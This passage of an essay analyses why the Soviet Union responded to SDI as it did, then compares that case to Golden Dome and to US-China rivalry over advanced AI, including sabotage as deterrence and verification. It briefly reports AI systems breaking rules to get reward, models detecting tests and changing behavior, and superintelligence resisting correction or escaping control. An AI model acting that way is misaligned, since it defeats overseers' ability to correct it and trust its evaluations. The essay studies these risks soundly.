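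The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar process in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and that this is often reasonable because nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory. They go wrong when they count ambiguous evidence as confirmation. The Soviet specialists who took SDI for a cover story did this. According to Hoffman, they reasoned that Americans "do nothing in vain".

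Jervis also found that governments tend to see a rival's actions as more centrally planned than they are. Moscow saw SDI as part of one coordinated plan, although few senior American officials had heard of the idea until shortly before Reagan's speech. Americans made the same mistake. In June 1985 Paul Nitze said the Soviets must see uses for missile defense, because "otherwise they would not be investing so much effort", but much of that effort came from ministries looking for money.

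### Hedging: how much belief a response requires

A government can have good reason to prepare for a threat that it does not expect to materialize. If a response costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *B*, it is worth funding when the chance of that harm is greater than *C*/*B*. The costs below roughly follow the Soviet estimates for Kontseptsiya-R, D-20 and SK-1000, and the value of 200 for *B* is invented.

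| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Chance of SDI's success that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap countermeasures | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ground-based defenses | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| A copy of the American program | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Buying countermeasures makes sense whether the buyer gives SDI a 2 percent chance of working or is sure it will work, so the purchase is almost no evidence of what the buyer believes. Only copying the program requires a strong belief that it will work. The analyst whose estimate fell from 20 to 17 percent has no reason to change either decision, because both figures are high enough to justify countermeasures and too low to justify copying the program.

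The table treats each response as if it were the only one. If the countermeasures prevent nine-tenths of the harm, only 20 remains. The ground-based defenses would then break even only if SDI were certain to succeed, and the copy would always cost more than it saved. A planner who cared only about defeating SDI should therefore start with the cheap countermeasures and probably stop there. The cost estimates by Lambeth and Lewis also suggest this.

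### What the dates show

The Soviet Union approved the expensive programs first, in July 1985, and the main program of missile countermeasures, Protivodeystviye, on August 8, 1987. Taken at face value, the 1985 decision implies that Soviet leaders thought SDI had at least an even chance of working, although their own experts had not told them this.

One explanation is that the 1985 decree funded research and left deployment for later. If the research costs 5 and the government spends the remaining 95 only if SDI turns out to work, it risks 5 for a possible gain of 105. Even a skeptic who gave SDI about a 5 percent chance of working could have voted for the research. The true cost was also lower than it appeared because much of the work predated SDI, as Podvig found.

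Some of the core countermeasure projects organized in 1987 had also begun earlier, in 1984 or before, and designers had been working on two new submarine missiles, West and Ost, before 1985. The dates therefore show when the leadership organized each group of projects and gave it political backing, which is not always when the work began.

The dates are a better test of whether observed progress mattered. According to Podvig, internal Soviet estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. The late 1984 decisions on Skif and Kontakt therefore cannot have rested on a careful assessment of the American program. The July 1985 decree could have, but there was little time to make such an assessment.

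Lambeth and Lewis make the best case that observed progress drove the Soviet response. They thought a major reason for Moscow's growing attention to SDI was "the progress shown by SDI itself". But their examples are a new organization to run the program, a plan to spend $26 billion over five years, and demonstrations of American technology such as the firing of an anti-satellite missile from an F-15 fighter. The first two show that Washington was serious, but they are not technical results. The anti-satellite missile was not part of SDI, and neither of its 1984 tests included an interception. Moscow's clearest reaction to something it had observed was to approve Kontakt to match that missile, nearly ten months before the American missile first hit a satellite on September 13, 1985.

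American statements about SDI may have influenced the Soviet response as much as tests did. Hoffman writes that Moscow took notice when Reagan described a global shield in his second inaugural address, in January 1985. The KGB's order to investigate SDI followed three and a half weeks later. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), argues that leaders judge a rival's intentions largely from vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military capabilities. The Soviet case fits this argument only partly, because the KGB seems to have reacted to a speech.

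Soviet officials closely followed evidence of whether Americans would keep paying for SDI. Lambeth and Lewis noticed that Soviet statements became less anxious as the program ran into budget trouble. They also thought a Soviet planner could reasonably bet against SDI, knowing that Americans had repeatedly cut strategic defenses first when money was short.

### Belief, institutional interest and diplomacy

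Belief in SDI explains why Soviet leaders would not ignore it, but it does not explain the order of their decisions well. It fits their 1985 decisions only if they rated the program far above what Velikhov was telling Gorbachev, and their 1987 decisions only if their belief had since fallen. There is some evidence that it fell, since Soviet estimates of what missile defenses could do became much more modest in 1987. But the Politburo had already asked for countermeasures in October 1986, the same month that the paper prepared for Reykjavik described an American lead in X-ray lasers.

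Institutional interest explains the Soviet response in 1985 much better than belief or observed progress does. The ministries already had large projects and needed a reason to fund them. Hoffman, using Kataev's notes, describes a package costing tens of billions of rubles that included some nearly abandoned or obsolete programs "hoping for a rebirth". The ministries could not have requested as much money for cheap countermeasures.

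The ministries also shaped the programs of 1987, but their interests cannot explain why the leadership turned to cheaper weapons. The leadership may have had other advice by then. Westwick notes that the Foreign Ministry created a scientific and technical council with experts from the Academy of Sciences, who could challenge what the military and the industry said about SDI. He does not say when it was created, so its influence on the 1987 decisions is uncertain.

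Diplomacy best explains that turn. The Politburo made its request two days after Reykjavik, and countermeasures suited Gorbachev's hopes for missile cuts far better than a Soviet laser in orbit did. Diplomacy explains little about 1985, when the talks had only just resumed.

Gorbachev's refusal of one option also suggests that diplomacy shaped the Soviet response. According to Hoffman, one proposal in Kataev's papers was to put 38 warheads on every SS-18 instead of 10. On 308 missiles, that would have added 8,624 warheads for a defense to stop. It would have required no new missiles and might have passed the hedging test easily, but it would have wrecked any agreement to cut strategic weapons. Gorbachev most likely refused because he hoped for such an agreement, though Hoffman does not give a reason.

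Observed technical progress explains very little of the Soviet response, and the response did not require much belief in SDI either. Soviet leaders only had to be unwilling to rule SDI out, and the defense industry and the arms talks determined how Moscow acted on that doubt. Better information about American tests would probably not have stopped the July 1985 decree, because the leadership already had skeptical advice and the ministries would still have wanted the money.

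In *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), the political scientist Jack Levy distinguished errors about a rival's capabilities from errors about its intentions. Soviet scientists were broadly right about what SDI could do, but other officials were more mistaken about its purpose, and no laboratory result could have corrected their error. Podvig thinks that if the two countries had not begun to disarm, they would have entered another round of the arms race whether or not SDI's technology worked.

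### Golden Dome

The United States is again planning a defense of its whole territory. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to design what is now called Golden Dome, a system meant to stop missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The order called for large numbers of interceptors in space to hit missiles in their boost phase.

China and Russia objected to the US Golden Dome before there was a design to assess. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, May 8, 2025) called the plan "deeply destabilizing". It accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing to strike first and then use missile defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Andropov had made the same argument four days after Reagan's speech. Trump presented his plans for Golden Dome twelve days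 after the joint statement. In May 2026, days after Trump had met Xi Jinping in Beijing, China and Russia called the project "a clear threat to strategic stability", as Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*. The space-based interceptors did not pass their first test milestone until that August.

Recent technical studies give them little reason to expect a working shield. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system carrying out Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, more than 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 interceptors and more than $70 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch. In 1984 Carter estimated,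 under different assumptions, that each added missile would require about 400 interceptors. The CBO also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The estimate describes "one illustrative approach", according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), and the Pentagon may build something else. But *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) considered a range of threats and interceptors and reached a similar result. It found that the United States would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, and that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures. Hitting warheads later in flight does not look much more promising. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a recent American Physical Society study which found that, within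 15 years, the current midcourse defense could not be expected to reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years and that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of his design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on that design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein gave the first public details in September. The first stage, due by 2028, will combine existing equipment to defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The second, due by 2035, will add new technologies, including directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

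By November 2026 the Golden Dome program had committed all its fiscal 2026 money, and its future funding was in doubt. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for fiscal 2027 through a one-time spending bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. Senate appropriators criticized this approach, proposed another $9.4 billion in regular funding and demanded an independent cost estimate. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but the program has released few specifics. A Russian or Chinese analyst reading such statements is in much the same position as the analyst in the updating example.

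In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that even an ineffective defense will make rivals build more weapons, because they respond to what it might become as well as to what it can do now. The two physicists, who helped lead the American Physical Society study, add that Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles, since the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026. The hedging model supports their argument, because if adding warheads is cheap, Moscow can think Golden Dome will almost certainly fail and still decide to add them.

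There is less evidence that Golden Dome has already caused a buildup. China was expanding its nuclear forces before Trump's order. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but one of them, Avangard, grew out of the Soviet Albatros project of 1987. As in the 1980s, officials may be using an American program to justify work already under way. The 2025 joint statement also served a diplomatic purpose by promoting a Chinese and Russian draft treaty against weapons in space. Without internal records like Kataev's, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reaction comes from belief, weapons makers or diplomacy.

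The first stage of the shield, which Guetlein announced in September, is much more modest than what Trump ordered in 2025. The reaction from Moscow and Beijing will partly test what drives their objections, which should soften if they are mainly responding to what the Pentagon is building but change little if the ambition of Trump's order matters more to them.

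## What the case shows about rivalry over advanced AI

Soviet analysts had to judge SDI before anyone had built it, whereas Chinese and American officials are judging AI when it is already used everywhere and improving fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI agents now play a crucial part in building new AI systems.

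Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some strategists think the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Against a nuclear power, it would probably have to prevent retaliation, which Soviet leaders feared SDI might help the United States do. Nobody has observed an AI that could do this, and nobody knows how fast AI could improve itself.

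### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how a country might gain such an advantage if AI took over AI research. If one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, 10,000 copies of it would do roughly the work of a million researchers. Experiments would still need time and computer chips, so research would not go a million times faster, but they argue that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

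If the United States reached this point six months before China, and each country then advanced at ten times the ordinary pace, the United States would be five years of ordinary progress ahead when China got there. Despite this large technological gap, China would reach every later stage only six months after the United States, because both would be moving at the same speed. The lead would be decisive only if the United States could use it to do something irreversible within about six months.

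China might also narrow the gap by stealing American models, although it has fewer advanced chips to run them on. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI improves very quickly, China may not notice in time to react, but if AI improves slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate.

Hendrycks and his coauthors distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". An AI-designed cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's power grid and other infrastructure would bring only the first, because the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would require overcoming those weapons too. AI might do this by finding submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, or making possible a missile defense that stopped any retaliation. All three are hypothetical, and the missile defense is the shield that Reagan asked for in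 1983.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that to escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. He thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

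Fearon doubts that physics and engineering would allow Reagan's shield, even with the help of AI. If they did, a rival could still deliver its bombs in other ways. It could smuggle small ones into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. Its missiles could also change course at random, and cheap decoys would give the defense's sensors many more objects to track. Fearon notes that Russian concern about American missile defense seems to have helped lead to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids such defenses.

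A disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. If an attacker had to destroy 100 submarines, launchers and other targets, and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per target, that chance would rise to about 90 percent. AI might bring such an improvement, but the attacker could not confirm it, because nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces. David Parnas had made much the same objection to SDI's software.

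This argument is strongest against methods people can already describe. Fearon complains that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, policy can't be discussed at all. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their objection is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence, but a government can't use it to estimate the danger.

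Countermeasures also take time to build. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a country's current deterrent, that the response would depend on politics and organizations, and that a race to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers. He argues only that a lead in AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and he takes no position on whether AI systems might act against people on their own.

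### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that rivals would wait to find out whether deterrence still worked. A government that feared an American monopoly could spy on the leading AI projects and then secretly tamper with their data or software, so that an expensive new model turned out badly. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers and power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. They argue that these threats would deter any government from trying for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and say it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

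They doubt that a country could protect its data centers, because an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get inside. They propose keeping data centers vulnerable, on the model of the ABM Treaty. Governments could agree not to fortify them, and could build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

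But sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, based on a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event. Soviet planners faced a milder form of this problem with Naryad-V, their slow anti-satellite interceptor, which they would have had to launch before a nuclear war began. Delaney notes that an AI project has no clear point where it becomes dangerous enough to attack. A country could keep adding computing power in small steps and never give its rival a clear reason to act. He adds that ambiguity can also deter, and that small early attacks might show what a rival will not tolerate.

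Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both hold, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

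Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe. If the first figure were 35 percent, the result would fall to about 13 percent. Delaney himself mentions a reason to lower the first figure, which is that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

China may also have better options. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the 2025 collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, learn from their work and then put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories rather than damage them. The Soviet response to SDI shows that a government can fear a rival's program for years and stop well short of attacking it, though it does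 not settle how China would behave. The main Soviet programs included weapons against SDI's satellites but no plan to attack its laboratories.

### What disbelief prevents and what it hides

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and that this may make preventive war less likely. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they warn that this could change if one side's AI were plainly and rapidly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in its rival's favor.

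The same disbelief could also lead people to overlook the danger of losing control of the AI they build. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain behavior, but they cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. Some systems have knowingly broken rules to get their reward. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might resist correction. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make loss of control more likely, because each side would have less time for safety research and a stronger reason to take risks.

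An AI that escaped American control could harm China as much as the United States. SDI posed no real equivalent of this risk. If the shield had failed, the United States would have wasted its money and the Soviet Union would have been no worse off. Because of this risk, a Chinese official could have good reason to fear the American AI program even if they were sure that Washington meant no harm or that American engineers would fail. The two governments also share an interest that Reagan and Gorbachev did not have in missile defense, since neither benefits if the other loses control of an AI.

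Scientists' doubts may not be enough to prevent a crisis. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that although it is far from clear that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, rivals might still take extreme action if they believed that it could and that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. The Soviet case supports part of this argument. Moscow responded to a shield that its own specialists doubted, but with research, countermeasures and diplomacy. Those responses did not require a belief that the danger was close or certain, as a preventive attack on a nuclear power presumably would.

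### What Chinese and American leaders believe

Published Chinese policy gives little support to the common American assumption that China is racing toward superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines the main documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit the country to a particular method. In an article in *People's Daily*, the government's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

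The Chinese government's actions point to the same conclusion. The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt to build superintelligence would probably need. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, but they invest far less than their American competitors. Some prominent Chinese scientists think AI will have to learn through a physical body before it can match people, so they expect less from building larger models alone.

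None of this reveals what Xi Jinping thinks in private. The Chinese documents are good evidence of current priorities because they are instructions to officials and companies about what to work on. That makes them stronger evidence than an assurance like Gorbachev's in 1985 that the Soviet Union was not developing a large missile defense, which was badly misleading. But they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe an American breakthrough was close.

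American leaders have spoken more openly about a race, but they disagree on the goal. Biden administration officials feared that China would reach AGI first and restricted its access to advanced chips partly for that reason. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and his 2025 action plan calls for "global dominance". Yet Sriram Krishnan, one of his White House advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's leading official on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country could win that contest for customers without gaining any power over its rivals' nuclear weapons.

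Companies have helped spread the idea of a race. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". Weeks later he coauthored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for dominance. The two positions are compatible, since the paper also calls for the United States to stay competitive, but a reader in Beijing might give more weight to the advertisement.

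Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The Soviet ministries that used SDI to win money for old projects fit this description well, though Rendall and colleagues do not name them. The resemblance is a reason to distrust what companies claim about China, but some of those claims may still be true, because a company can profit from a real danger.

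### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

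The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI, so the American name doesn't necessarily mean that the leaders expect superintelligence. Assuming that it does would be similar to the mistake Soviet analysts made when they read confident American statements about SDI as evidence of technical progress.

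Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

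These talks are evidence that both governments see some danger in AI and want a way to discuss it, but not that either leader believes AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. An incident channel would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, for example if an AI system launched a cyberattack that its owner had not ordered. The September agreement also did not limit what either country may build. Gorbachev had refused to cut missiles unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory. Xi signed trade deals in Washington without asking for any comparable limit on American AI, which suggests that he did not regard it as an immediate threat to China's survival.

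American chip policy is just as hard to interpret. In October, Rendall and colleagues cited the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened the controls again.

### How far the comparison with SDI holds

Fearon uses SDI to argue that countermeasures would defeat a missile shield designed by AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the ABM Treaty to argue for mutual vulnerability. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from the Soviet record.

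| | SDI in the 1980s | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible progress | Tests of components | Working products, but no known way to disarm a nuclear power |
| Developers | A government program | Mostly private companies, some with military contracts |
| Uses | Missile defense, with some benefits for other weapons | Almost any kind of mental work |
| Speed | Decades to full deployment | Disputed, from a few years to decades |
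| Countermeasures | Probably far cheaper than the shield | Probably affordable for protecting nuclear forces; very risky if they involve attacking a rival's AI |
| Checking a promise | Large tests and deployments in space were easy to see | Large data centers are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify |

Soviet analysts could not tell whether SDI would work at all, whereas visible progress in AI has shown that the technology works. That progress is weaker evidence that a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of this at 20 percent. If progress as fast as today's is 95 percent likely when such an advantage is possible and 80 percent likely when it is not, seeing that progress raises the estimate to only 23 percent. These figures are invented, but the two likelihoods are close because AI that writes better software would be valuable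 in either case. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be more informative, because the argument that a lead would grow depends on that speedup.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring AI capability. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count it as they count planes and missiles, and that existing tests are often inaccurate. Some models can detect a test and change their behavior. Two governments could therefore examine the same public models and disagree about which country was ahead.

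Private development makes intentions harder to judge. An American company may build a powerful model to sell it, with no military plan, but foreign officials may not believe this. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military experts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, which Google owned, that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The experts consistently treated it as a sign of American state power, much as Moscow had seen more central planning behind SDI than there was. They had some basis for seeing a connection between companies and the state, and that connection has since grown stronger. The Pentagon has offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

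A government also has less control over its companies' statements than over its own. Reagan's aides could have asked him to stop describing SDI as a roof. Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to oversell AGI's military power to an insecure rival, but he admits that Washington has a small voice compared with companies that want to attract investors.

Because AI has many uses, heavy investment in it by the United States or China is poor evidence that either government believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Hardly anyone would have paid for orbiting battle stations except to stop missiles, so the SDI budget was at least a rough guide to American interest in missile defense. A company, however, may build a huge data center to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions, and China would invest heavily in AI even if its leaders were certain that no country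 could ever dominate the others. AI's many uses also mean that both countries would give up far more under a ban than the United States would have by abandoning SDI.

If the forecasts of rapid self-improvement are right, speed is the most important difference between SDI and advanced AI. Soviet designers could leave faster engines to the missiles of the mid-1990s. They could not have waited that long if a shield could have gone from laboratory to orbit in six months. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s, and thought armed forces and economies would then take more than a few years to use it widely.

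Even very fast research would not remove every delay. Fearon observes that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, tests and people who know how to use it. If these steps take years, a rival has time to respond after the first signs of danger. Software is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new cyberweapon as soon as it works. Countries therefore have good reason to protect their nuclear command systems before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

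Such preparations make sense for the same reason Soviet countermeasures did, since a cheap response is justified even if the danger is unlikely. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, giving crews printed code tables, and adding decoys. He gives no cost estimates, but most of these measures use existing technology and would also help against ordinary hackers. An attack on American data centers might also use little equipment, but it could start a nuclear war, so a government would need far more confidence in the danger to justify it. If these preparations removed most of the threat to its nuclear forces, it would have even less reason to attack.

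Those measures would not protect a country from falling behind economically, or from an AI that nobody controlled. A government worried mainly about its economy would have reason to compete, and one worried about uncontrolled AI would have reason to cooperate on safety. The Soviet Union did not have to weigh these aims against each other in the same way, because countermeasures that preserved its ability to retaliate dealt with most of the military threat from SDI.

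### Restraint that a rival could check

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use an advantage to destroy them. They identify two problems. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once AI has made it vastly more powerful. The people who make the promise may also leave office or change their minds. Reagan's offer to share SDI had both problems.

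The two authors consider public commitments, which a government would damage its reputation by breaking, and stronger measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. Developers could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. Delaney considers a version in which the model would also block attempts to build a replacement without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also have to confirm that the military's own copy of the model followed the same rules. The old dispute over capability and intent would return, and it would be harder to settle because the capability is in software.

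Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain, as they are now. Suppose a Chinese planner sees a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 6 percent. Reassurance that cut the last figure to 20 percent would halve the danger to 3 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why partial reassurance can matter. It can work without earning complete trust, as long as it keeps the danger below the level at which a desperate act would look worthwhile.

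Even partial reassurance works better if the other side can check it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, argue in the 2025 collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for verification because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that the leading governments and companies agree to make military AI easier to recognize, for instance by running it on separate hardware. The agreement Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would also be hard to verify, because no satellite could show whether an officer had considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it.

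Brundage is more optimistic about the largest AI systems. A chip can do only so many calculations each second, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could track those chips and ask their owners to account for how they used them. The computing capacity left unexplained, which he calls "dark compute", would limit secret work. That limit would be looser than the one on SDI, because better software can get more out of the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a project and report only whether it had broken the rules, but both sides would first have to trust the inspectors.

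Some cooperation needs less verification. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. For the same reason, they propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control. China could test such a method on its own models immediately, whereas Reagan offered to share a shield that nobody knew how to build. But a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army. The two governments would therefore have to separate the technology they wanted to share from the rest, a problem Roald Sagdeev also saw in Reagan's offer.
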